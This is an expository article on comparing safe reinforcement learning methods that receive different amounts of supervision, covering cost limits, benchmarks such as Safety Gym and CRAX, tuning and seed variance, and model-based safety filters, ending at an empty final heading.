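# Comparing safe reinforcement learning methods that receive different amounts of supervision

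## What safe reinforcement learning methods are given, and why it matters for comparing them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error in an environment, which may be a physical machine or a simulation. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation (the state), chooses an action, and gets back a number (the reward) and the next state. Its policy is the rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. An episode is a series of steps that ends when, for instance, a robot reaches its goal or falls over, and then a new episode begins. The sum of the rewards in an episode is called the return, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected return. Bista (2026) points out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody gives the agent the correct action,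 and that its own choices determine which data it sees next.

Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) adds a requirement to avoid specified harmful events, such as collisions. Each such event is a violation, also called a "failure" or "catastrophe" in some papers. The standard definition, from *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), is learning policies that maximize expected return while respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes".

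Safe RL methods rarely get the same resources. One may have a model of the robot's physics, another recorded driving data, a third a person ready to stop the agent, and a fourth more training time. Supervision means any help with safety or the task that does not come from the agent's own counted experience, and a supervision budget is the amount of it that a method may use. If two methods have different budgets, the difference in their violation counts may be due entirely to the help, not the learning algorithm.

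### Rewards, costs and limits

Most work in the field uses a model called the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Besides the reward $r_t$, the environment returns a cost $c_t$ at each step, often 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. For a policy $\pi$ and an episode of $H$ steps, the expected return and the expected cost are

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c_t\Big],$$

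and the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d .$$

If each violation has a cost of 1, the cost limit $d$ is the highest average number of violations per episode that a policy may have, so any limit above zero permits some. Because the limit applies only to the average, a policy with no violations in nine of every ten episodes and 100 in the tenth satisfies a limit of 10. Many papers also multiply the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as a crash at the start.

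*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety requirement, including a limit on expected cost per episode. The strictest require the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability 1, and some researchers use them when the agent must be safe even while learning. A method that keeps average cost under a limit and a method that forbids every violation solve different problems, even if both papers report "cost".

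The word "horizon" has two meanings here. The episode horizon, $H$, is the number of steps in one episode. The training horizon is the total number of steps over which learning and safety are measured. The cost limit applies to each episode, but cost accumulates over all of training. For example, with episodes of 1,000 steps, a limit of 10 and a million steps of training, an agent that incurs exactly the limit in every episode accumulates 10,000 units of cost.

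Theoretical work usually expresses the training horizon as a number of episodes, $K$. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier algorithms allowed a total constraint violation that grew roughly as $\sqrt{K}$. Constraint violation here means expected cost above the limit, added up over episodes, rather than a count of events. At that rate, going from 10,000 episodes to a million multiplies the total by ten and divides the average per episode by ten. The same algorithm can therefore appear to get safer in a paper that reports the average and to do more harm in one that reports the total.

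Training also produces a sequence of policies $\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, and the constraint may apply to all of them or only to the last. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) writes the stricter version as $J_C(\pi_k)\le d$ at every iteration. If the agent trains in a simulator, the looser version is enough because only the final policy can hurt anyone. A robot that learns on the factory floor needs the stricter version because its early policies are dangerous.

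### Two standard baselines

Two methods serve as the usual points of comparison. Lagrangian methods turn the constraint into a penalty whose weight changes during training. The agent maximizes $J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$, and after each round of experience the weight moves by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. While cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and unsafe behavior becomes more expensive; once cost drops below the limit, $\lambda$ falls again. Bista describes the weight as a learned price of violating the constraint. The price lags behind the behavior, though. Stooke and colleagues observed that $\lambda$ accumulates past errors, much like a badly tuned thermostat, so cost overshoots the limit and then swings around it. They damped the swings by letting $\lambda$ respond to the current error and its rate of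 change as well. Researchers usually attach the penalty to an existing learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which gives the name PPO-Lagrangian.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced, tries to keep every intermediate policy near the limit. At each update it looks for the change that most improves estimated return, under two conditions: the estimated cost of the new policy must not exceed $d$, and the new policy must stay within a distance $\delta$ of the old one, because the estimates hold only nearby. If no such change exists, CPO takes a recovery step that does nothing except reduce cost. The theoretical guarantee is

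$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ bounds how far the new choice of actions shifts expected future cost in any one state. This is a loose promise. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the extra term comes to about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. The theory behind it also presupposes a starting policy that already satisfies the constraint, which is a kind of help in itself.

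Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian baseline on simulated robots that earned reward for running in a circle or collecting apples. They gave the baseline the same restricted policy updates as CPO, so the main difference was how the penalty was set. CPO held cost close to the limit. The baseline usually ended up within the limit but exceeded it earlier in training. With a four-legged robot, its cost spiked after the agent learned to run, around iteration 350. Starting $\lambda$ at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the simplest robot within the limit but could cut its return substantially. However, Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better, so the ranking is not settled.

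A fixed penalty, a seemingly simpler alternative to both, requires someone to repeat the training to find the right weight. In the same experiments, a weight of 1 left the four-legged robot with very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward, so the right value lies between them. The extra training runs form the method's tuning budget, and each has its own violations.

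### Why an agent needs help

Both baselines learn about harm from the cost signal, which arrives only after the harm has occurred. Suppose two environments are identical except for one action in one state, which opens a shortcut to a large reward in the first environment and wrecks the robot in the second. An agent without prior knowledge receives the same data in both until it takes the action, so no learning algorithm can make it behave differently in the two environments before then. If it eventually takes the action, it causes a violation in the second environment. If it never does, it is safe in both but gives up the reward in the first.

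García and Fernández also conclude in their survey that, without some external knowledge, an exploring agent has to visit an undesirable state before that state can be labeled undesirable. In some environments, the agent cannot recover from even one such visit.

An agent may learn that an action is harmful by trying a similar one, which softens the argument. After crashing at 60 kilometers per hour, for example, it has good reason not to try 61. But the first crash still happens, and the belief that similar actions have similar effects is itself an assumption that a designer built in. The argument shows that some violations are unavoidable, but not how many. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that discovers unsafe states only by visiting them. Their method builds a simplified map from past experience, picks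 out the parts that lead to trouble and lets the agent practice there offline. Compared with two standard algorithms, it reduced violations during real exploration by 40.3% on average, with comparable reward, but came well short of eliminating them.

Liu and colleagues proved that an agent that knows just one strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin, can learn with zero constraint violation with arbitrarily high probability. The return it loses while learning still grows only as about $\sqrt{K}$. If such a policy exists but the agent does not know it, they guarantee only that total violation stays bounded however long training lasts. If a table showed only the two violation totals, readers would attribute the known policy's contribution to the first algorithm.

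*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) divides methods into those that are safe once training has converged and those that are also safe during training. Many in the second group assume known equations of motion, a simulator of the real system or a safe starting policy. One common design returns the policy to a region known to be safe whenever it leaves, and defining that region requires considerable prior knowledge of the environment.

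### Kinds of supervision and their units

García and Fernández sort external knowledge into initial knowledge, demonstrations and teacher advice. They divide teacher advice by whether the learner or the teacher starts the exchange. Each kind of knowledge is naturally measured in its own unit.

| Kind of help | Example | Natural unit |
|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | A dynamics model, a safe fallback controller, a test for unsafe states, a policy from an earlier task | Each assumption by name, plus the steps or hours spent obtaining it |
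| Demonstrations | Recordings of a person or controller doing the task | Transitions (recorded steps), or hours of demonstration |
| Advice on request | The agent asks what a mentor would do in the current state | Mentor queries |
| Advice by intervention | A supervisor blocks an action or takes control for a while | Blocks or takeovers, their length, and hours spent watching |

The units used to measure supervision cannot be converted into one another. A thousand queries take an automatic controller a little computing time but take a surgeon weeks. A person who blocks dangerous actions has to watch the harmless ones too, so counting only the blocks understates the work.

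Initial knowledge is the hardest kind of supervision to count, partly because the safety violations involved in acquiring it can be easy to overlook. García and Fernández note that an agent which reuses knowledge from an earlier task had to learn that task first, and not always safely. Any violations during that learning occurred in someone else's experiment or in an earlier stage of the same one. García and Fernández also warn that a good start is not enough, since later exploration leads to states that the initial knowledge doesn't cover.

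The amount of supervision is also a poor guide to its usefulness. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) used an automatic controller as the teacher, one that performed the task safely but far from optimally. For a simulated helicopter, the paper first stored everything the controller did over 100 episodes, about 600,000 state-action pairs, and had the agent copy the nearest one. The helicopter kept crashing because small copying errors added up until it reached states unlike any in the recording. The paper's algorithm, PI-SRL, solves this by handing control back to the teacher whenever the current state is too far from every stored one. It does this while the agent is learning to imitate, and again later while the agent tries small random variations to find something better. The controller therefore supplies both demonstrations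 and advice, and a report that listed only the stored examples would leave out the advice.

Like supervision, extra training steps can improve a method's results, but they don't count as supervision because they are the agent's own experience. A method's sample budget is the number of environment steps it may use. This budget matters in a comparison whenever one method did part of its learning before its steps were counted.

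### An invented comparison

In an invented example, method A is pretrained on 200,000 recorded steps and then has 10 violations in 50,000 steps of training. Method B has no pretraining and has 100 violations in 250,000 steps of training. Both final policies perform the task equally well.

| What is counted | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in the reported run | 10 | 100 | A |
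| Violations per 1,000 reported steps | 0.2 | 0.4 | A |
| Steps in the reported run | 50,000 | 250,000 | A |
| All steps, including pretraining | 250,000 | 250,000 | Equal |
| All violations, if the recorded steps contain none | 10 | 100 | A |
| All violations, if the recorded steps contain 1 per 1,000 | 210 | 100 | B |

On the reported run alone, A looks ten times safer and five times more efficient. Once the recorded steps are counted, A is no longer more efficient. It is still safer overall only if fewer than 90 violations, or 0.45 per 1,000 recorded steps, occurred while someone collected the recording, and the reported run doesn't include that count. The count might be well below 90 if a careful human operator made the recording, or far above it if an untrained agent explored at random.

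Even the complete total does not show which method is better for every purpose. If the recording already existed, for example as the log of a machine in service for years, using it caused no additional harm, and someone choosing a method today could reasonably ignore its violations. If a laboratory collected the recording specially and then reused it for 20 similar tasks, each task's share of the 200 violations would be 10, and A would again have fewer violations than B, 20 against 100. B's total also does not show when the violations occurred. All 100 might fall in the first 50,000 steps, with none in the next 200,000, or they might continue at a steady rate to the end.

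## Benchmarks that give every method the same number of steps

The usual safe RL benchmark prevents unequal help in the simplest way, by allowing none. Every algorithm trains on the same simulated tasks, for the same number of steps and under the same cost limit, with no teacher, recorded data or model of the robot. So no method can start with the benefit of 200,000 uncounted steps, as method A did in the invented example. But these rules cover only the counted run, so researchers can still tune one method more carefully than another. The rules also don't specify how many runs are needed to tell a real difference from chance.

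### The Safety Gym protocol

OpenAI set the pattern for these benchmarks in 2019 with Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, says that earlier papers had used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to identify the most promising methods.

Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which turns and slides on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot must reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. Each combination of robot and task has versions with no hazards, some hazards and many hazards, so 18 of the 27 environments test safety. The hazards include danger zones on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects. Their layout changes at random before each episode,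 which prevents the agent from memorizing a safe path. The agent receives a cost of 1 for each step in which the robot does something unsafe, whether it touches one hazard or several.

Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so a robot may spend up to 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. Ray and colleagues ran each algorithm three times in each environment, each time with a different seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed affects the agent's initial policy and its random choices while exploring.

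The protocol has three measures. Two describe the policy at the end of training: its average return and its average cost per episode. The third, the cost rate, covers the whole of training:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total number of steps}}.$$

A run whose average episode meets the limit has a cost rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025. Over 10 million steps, that is 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues preferred the rate to the total because it allows a rough comparison between runs of different lengths, though they conceded that the average over a very long run can hide a bad start. A run whose cost swings widely can also have the same rate as a steady one.

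The ranking puts every agent that breaks the cost limit at the end of training below every agent that meets it. Among agents that meet the limit after equal training, one beats another if it has a higher return without a higher cost rate, or a lower cost rate without a lower return. The table shows averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO, which ignores cost, scores 1. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which CPO builds on, also ignores cost.

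| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method but ranks below both because it exceeded the cost limit in almost every environment. Neither Lagrangian method ranks above the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate. With the four-legged robot, both stayed near the limit largely by not doing the task, and their returns were at most 5% of PPO's.

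This reverses the ranking in the 2017 experiments of Achiam and colleagues, although Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 version used to adjust the cost signal, so the two experiments tested somewhat different algorithms under the same name.

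### Longer runs and shared help

In 2023 Jiaming Ji, Borong Zhang and colleagues released Safety-Gymnasium, a maintained and extended version of Safety Gym, along with SafePO, a library of safe RL algorithms. A researcher can now compare a new method with a dozen existing methods without having to implement them. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) compares its method with ten others this way, running each for 20 million steps with five seeds.

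In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark that runs the simulation itself on a graphics processor. It reaches about a million steps per second on simple tasks, and its peak speed is 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium on the same machine. They trained seven safe RL methods and plain PPO for 500 million steps, with ten seeds, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

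| Comparison | Steps per run | Seeds | Cost limit | Cost per run at the limit, with 1,000-step episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 10 million (Doggo: 100 million) | 3 | 25 | 250,000 (Doggo: 2.5 million) |
| SB-TRPO | 20 million | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| CRAX | 500 million | 10 | 25 | 12.5 million |

An agent that exactly meets the cost limit of 25 accumulates 50 times as much cost in CRAX as Point or Car does in Safety Gym. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but because there are so many, neither benchmark shows how a method would perform if it were allowed only a few hundred.

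No method dominated in CRAX. PPO-Lagrangian stayed under the cost limit in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level but had the highest return of any safe method in only two. P3O, which raises a penalty on cost while the agent exceeds the limit, ranked first in eight combinations and was safe in 71%. FOCOPS, which restricts the size of each policy update much as CPO does, ranked first in six and was safe in 83%. Small differences in cost can change these counts, because a method just over the limit can't rank first. In the easiest version of Point Goal, where a simple robot moves between goals, FOCOPS had a return of 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was over the limit. PPO-Lagrangian ranked first with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9.

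CRAX also measures cost during training, but differently from Safety Gym. If $\hat C(t)$ is the cost per episode after $t$ steps and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$, the cumulative violation is

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt .$$

Cumulative violation is the average overshoot as a fraction of the cost limit. An agent that always has a cost of 24 and an agent that never has any both score 0, whereas Safety Gym's cost rate distinguishes them. Even this lenient measure changes the order of the methods. Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods on the easiest level of each task. P3O learned fastest on average but had the highest cumulative violation on all but one task. On a task where a humanoid robot must walk without exceeding a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the cost limit itself, although its final policy was safe.

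Every method in these benchmarks receives the same help. Designers wrote a cost function that detects every unsafe step, and in Safety Gym they added small rewards for moving toward the goal. The robots also get a separate set of noise-free distance readings for each kind of object, which the simulator computes from the objects' true positions. Tomilin and colleagues tested agents that had to use camera images instead. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful, not even PPO, which has no cost limit to meet. On the other three, returns fell and the limit became harder to meet. Standard benchmark results therefore apply to agents whose designers have already solved perception.

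Methods given the same number of steps can also use very different amounts of computation. Some algorithms discard each transition after one round of updates, while others store it and learn from it repeatedly. In a CRAX test on a robot arm, an algorithm that stores transitions used each one about 16 times and took 41 minutes to complete 500 million steps, compared with 13 minutes for PPO. In the SB-TRPO experiments, PPO-Lagrangian's updates took roughly 270 times as long as SB-TRPO's. Holding steps equal is right when each step adds wear to a real robot, but in a simulator computing time may be scarcer.

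The number of steps a method needs also depends on the simulator and training setup. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian to control a four-legged robot under a speed limit, using nearly the same task in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. Both versions ended with a return near 3,000 and a cost near 25, but learning leveled off after about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The two setups differ in how they simulate contact, in network size and in how they handle extreme actions. Such differences alone could explain a twofold gap in efficiency between two papers.

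Researchers can choose to count earlier training in an equal-step budget. In another CRAX experiment, PPO trained on the task for half of the steps while ignoring cost, and a safe RL method then continued from PPO's policy for the other half. This pretraining helped on one of the four tasks that Tomilin and colleagues discuss, where a walking robot must step around hazards. On the robot arm task, most methods exceeded the cost limit after pretraining. The step count is fair, but a comparison of final policies leaves out the cost that PPO incurred during its half.

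### Tuning outside the count

Every algorithm has settings that someone must choose before training. Ray and colleagues adjusted theirs by hand until each class of algorithm performed reasonably, and warned that the results might not show any algorithm at its best. CRAX shows how much these settings can matter. Tomilin and colleagues took four methods and changed one setting at a time, with three seeds and 300 million steps per run. The table gives the returns on the easiest version of Point Push, in which a robot pushes a block to a goal.

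| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 instead of 0.0005 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |
| Entropy coefficient 0.02 instead of 0.005 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |
| Clip 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | not used |

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the policy, the entropy coefficient sets how strongly the agent is rewarded for acting more randomly, and the clip restrains how far one round of updates can move the policy. PPO-PID is Stooke and colleagues' variant of PPO-Lagrangian with a damped penalty weight. Its return rises almost sevenfold between the lowest and highest learning rates. Final cost hardly changes, staying between 24.2 and 25.9 in every entry in the table.

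FOCOPS is clearly the best of the four methods with the default settings but the worst with the highest learning rate. Using the same settings for every method does not solve this problem, because the higher entropy coefficient more than doubles the return of the other three methods and cuts that of FOCOPS by two fifths. Tomilin and colleagues also varied a setting that only FOCOPS has, in longer runs of 500 million steps. Its return reached 71.2, still below the returns of the other methods with a smaller clip. The main CRAX comparison uses the defaults, which come from a library tuned for walking robots without safety limits, and FOCOPS ranks first on this task in that comparison. On Point Goal, however, nearly all settings gave similar returns.

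Such a search can take more steps than the experiment itself. For a PPO-based method, the search over shared settings covered at least 11 configurations. With three seeds per configuration and 300 million steps per seed, that is 9.9 billion steps on one task, compared with 5 billion for the ten reported runs. Episodes of Point Push last 2,000 steps, so an agent that stays at the cost limit would accumulate about 124 million units of cost during the search and 62.5 million in the reported runs. A table of results per reported step leaves out the cost accumulated during the search.

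SB-TRPO is an example of uneven tuning in an otherwise careful comparison. The algorithm modifies CPO for tasks in which any violation is unacceptable. Before each update, it estimates $c_k^*$, the lowest cost that any policy close to the current one could achieve. It then looks for the nearby policy with the highest return that satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le J_C(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big).$$

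If the current cost is 10 and the lowest reachable cost is 6, $\beta=0.75$ requires the next policy to have a cost of 7 or less, which leaves some freedom to improve return. With $\beta=1$, the rule requires the full reduction every time, as CPO does.

Wagner and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.9 and used 0.75 for all tasks. They ran the ten competitors with SafePO's default settings and changed only the cost limit, to 0. A few numerical settings also differ between methods. For example, the new method used 50 iterations to compute each update direction, while CPO used 15. The limit of 0 is particularly awkward for Lagrangian methods because cost can never be below 0, so their penalty weight never falls. The weight's starting value and step size therefore matter a great deal, and both were defaults from a library whose tasks usually have a limit of 25.

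Wagner and colleagues scored each method by its share of episodes without any violation and by its safe reward, the average return when every episode with a violation counts as 0. They also reran four competitors with a limit of 15. On the hardest version of Point Goal, the change transformed two of them. (C-TRPO is a close relative of CPO, and RCPO is a Lagrangian method.)

| Method on Point Goal | Cost limit | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward |
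|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | none | 68% | 1.6 |
| C-TRPO | 0 | 88% | −2.2 |
| C-TRPO | 15 | 66% | 1.2 |
| RCPO | 0 | 85% | 0.0 |
| RCPO | 15 | 71% | 1.0 |

The competitors look safe but useless with a limit of 0, but they come close to SB-TRPO with a limit of 15. On another task, in which a swimming robot must obey a speed limit, training with a limit of 15 led all four methods to violate the speed constraint in nearly every episode. Wagner and colleagues conclude that nobody should tune the limit, because it represents how much harm is acceptable, and here no harm is acceptable. That is a good reason to judge every method by its violation-free episodes, but a weaker reason to train every method with a limit of 0. A researcher who wants no violations could still search for the training limit that produces the fewest, though Wagner and colleagues report results only for 0 and 15.

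The choice of $\beta$ alone does not explain the result. Across the whole range of $\beta$ tested, SB-TRPO traded return against safety along a nearly straight line, and the other methods mostly fell below it. However, the comparison has a full line for SB-TRPO and only one or two points for each of the other methods.

### Bunched and scattered violations

Average cost per episode also hides how violations are distributed. On the swimming task, 98% of SB-TRPO's episodes had no violation, compared with 90% for CUP, another competitor, even though SB-TRPO's average cost was about six times as high (0.87 against 0.14). Dividing average cost by the share of unsafe episodes gives roughly 44 units per unsafe episode for SB-TRPO and 1.4 for CUP. SB-TRPO rarely broke the speed limit but stayed over it for a long time when it did, while CUP broke it briefly in about one in ten episodes.

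SB-TRPO is better if a single moment above the limit destroys the machine, because then the number of unsafe episodes matters. CUP is better if damage builds up with time above the limit. The results varied too much between seeds to establish which kind of violation each algorithm tends to produce, but they do show that two averages can rank the same algorithms in opposite orders.

### How much identical runs differ

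Safety Gym used only three seeds to limit computing costs. To find out how many are enough, Tomilin and colleagues ran every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks. They calculated the margin of error of the final score (half the width of the 95% confidence interval) for smaller numbers of seeds. On average, the margin was about 90% of the score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. It shrank slowly beyond five, and on the hardest tasks it was still around 30% with 20 seeds because some runs never learned a useful policy.

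Results from a few seeds can also look more certain than they are. On two tasks, the margin was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. One of these tasks was Point Push, the task in the tuning table above. Each entry in that table uses three seeds, so small differences between entries mean little. The effect of the smaller clip is more believable because it raised returns by a factor of at least 2.4 in three methods.

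Using more seeds reduces the effect of chance, but reusing the same seeds does not remove it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained two sets of agents on a simulated racetrack with the same five seeds and the same settings. For one seed, the agent's average cost over the last ten rounds of training was 32.6 in the first set, above the limit of 25, and 12.1 in the second.

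### A pretrained model in an equal-step comparison

Tetteh and Fleming studied a kind of help that step counts do not measure. Their method combines PPO-Lagrangian with CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well an image matches a sentence. Every fourth step, CLIP compares a picture of the scene with four sentences describing good driving and four describing danger, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". The score for good driving adds a small bonus to the reward, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to reflect CLIP's confidence. The method uses the danger score when updating the penalty weight. CLIP does not change during training.

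Both methods trained for a million steps in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with a cost limit of 25. The version with CLIP also received about 250,000 scored images per run, eight human-written sentences and whatever CLIP had learned beforehand. The images showed the road from above, a view the driving policy never receives in either version. Training with CLIP took 24% to 34% longer. In the earlier table's terms, CLIP is both initial knowledge and an adviser queried about 250,000 times per run.

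The main measure was the share of test episodes with a cost above 100, four times the limit, which Tetteh and Fleming call catastrophes.

| MetaDrive setting | Seeds | Without CLIP | With CLIP | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |

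On Hard, which has the densest traffic and the largest map, the catastrophe rate was 12.2 points lower with CLIP. But when Tetteh and Fleming trained the CLIP version again with the same configuration, its catastrophe rate differed from the first set of runs by 7.5 points on Easy, 6.8 on Medium and 8.2 on Hard. On the four Hard seeds that both sets shared, the difference was 11.5 points, almost as large as the reported benefit. The benefit on Hard probably isn't pure chance, because nine of the ten seeds had fewer catastrophes with CLIP. But its size is very uncertain, and the evidence that CLIP led to more catastrophes on Easy is just as clear.

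Some of the benefit may also come from driving less, because a car that barely moves doesn't hit anything. In the Hard setting, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and a very low return, compared with 5.2% without it.

In the racetrack experiments, the apparent effect of CLIP depends heavily on the baseline. Tetteh and Fleming trained two versions of PPO-Lagrangian without CLIP for a million steps each. One made 10 passes over each batch of data and started with a penalty weight of 0. The other matched the version with CLIP, with 40 passes and a starting weight of 0.001. The catastrophe rate was 8.0% with CLIP, 18.3% for the baseline with different settings and 2.5% for the matched baseline. CLIP therefore appears to prevent more than half of catastrophes when compared with the first baseline, but to triple them when compared with the second. Both comparisons would satisfy a rule that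 requires only equal steps. The matched baseline had just two runs, and no agent completed even the first of the track's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes, so Tetteh and Fleming draw no conclusion about safety from this task.

Their other controls reveal more about how the help works. Removing the danger score from the penalty update barely changed the final training cost on the racetrack, from 40.2 to 40.7. When they recalculated the penalty weights without the danger score for 189 training runs, no weight changed by more than 0.0004. They also tested whether any of CLIP's scores rises before a collision. For each score, they computed the probability that it is higher on a step shortly before a collision than on another step without contact, where 50% would be chance. The probabilities were between 15% and 50% when they looked 1 to 40 steps ahead, so none of the scores tended to rise before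 a collision.

If the benefit in MetaDrive is real, it must, by elimination, come from the reward bonus. The controls do not show whether the bonus must depend on the image CLIP scores in order to help. On Hard, the confidence multiplier was typically above 0.9, so the bonus was almost always active. A vaguer set of sentences, such as "the car is driving safely", worked nearly as well as the detailed ones, with a catastrophe rate of 22.2%. Both facts are compatible with a bonus that helps regardless of the image. A control that gives a constant bonus of the same average size at every step would separate the effect of CLIP's scores from that of a higher reward.

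Nobody appears to have published comparable reruns of a safe RL method that uses a teacher. Such a study would have to repeat the teacher's training as well as the student's, because a teacher that learned from earlier agents also varies between runs.

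## Methods that start with a model or a safe controller

The equal-step benchmarks give no method a model of the robot, so every agent must learn about danger from its own violations. An engineer who knows the equations of motion can predict many crashes. Safety filters use such predictions to check each action before the robot carries it out, and papers often report zero violations for them. Whether this means a filter is safer than a learner without a model depends on how much the designers knew beforehand and how accurate that knowledge was.

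### How a safety filter works

A safety filter sits between the agent and the environment. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A model predicts which states the action could lead to.
3. The filter checks whether the system could still stay safe from each of those states.
4. If it could, the filter passes the action on unchanged. If not, the filter sends a safe action instead.

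Suppose a car is driving toward a wall at 20 meters per second, and its brakes can slow it by 8 meters per second every second. It needs $20^2/(2\cdot 8)=25$ meters to stop. The agent acts ten times per second and always proposes to hold its speed, which brings the car 2 meters closer each time. At 28 meters, the filter allows the action because 26 meters would remain. At 26 meters, only 24 would remain, so the filter brakes fully and the car stops 1 meter from the wall. A filter that checked only for a collision in the next step would have braked too late to prevent the crash.

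*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three designs. Action replacement replaces an unsafe action with a random safe one or with a fallback controller's action, such as full braking. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. Action masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses.

Many projection filters plan several steps ahead. If the agent proposes $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the filter looks for planned actions $v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}$ and predicted states $z_0,\dots,z_N$ that solve

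$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}}\lVert a_t-v_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_0=s_t,\quad z_{k+1}=f(z_k,v_k),\quad z_k\in X,\quad z_N\in X_{\text{term}} .$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X$ contains the permitted states, and $X_{\text{term}}$ is a smaller set in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The robot must also be able to perform the planned actions. It executes only $v_0$, and the filter plans again at the next step. If the filter finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the old one, which still ends in $X_{\text{term}}$. So if a safe plan exists at the start and the model is correct, one exists at every later step, and there are no violations.

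### What the designer must know

This argument requires a model, a bound on the model's error, a set of states in which safety can continue, a fallback controller for that set, and sufficiently accurate sensors. In the car example, the model is the braking strength. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 6 meters per second every second, the car needs 33 meters to stop. The filter still brakes only at 26 meters from the wall, so the car hits it at about 9 meters per second.

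*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) handles model error by assuming an upper bound on it and tightening the constraints to match. A designer who knows only that the braking strength lies between 6 and 10 would plan with 6, and the filter would intervene more than 33 meters from the wall. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover everything the real system might do that matters for safety. They say a method with a hard guarantee is not applicable where no such model exists.

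Even with correct equations, the safe set can be hard to compute. Krasowski and colleagues report that one general method, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, becomes infeasible for systems with more than four state variables, and a drone that moves freely in three dimensions has twelve.

### A wrong model against no model

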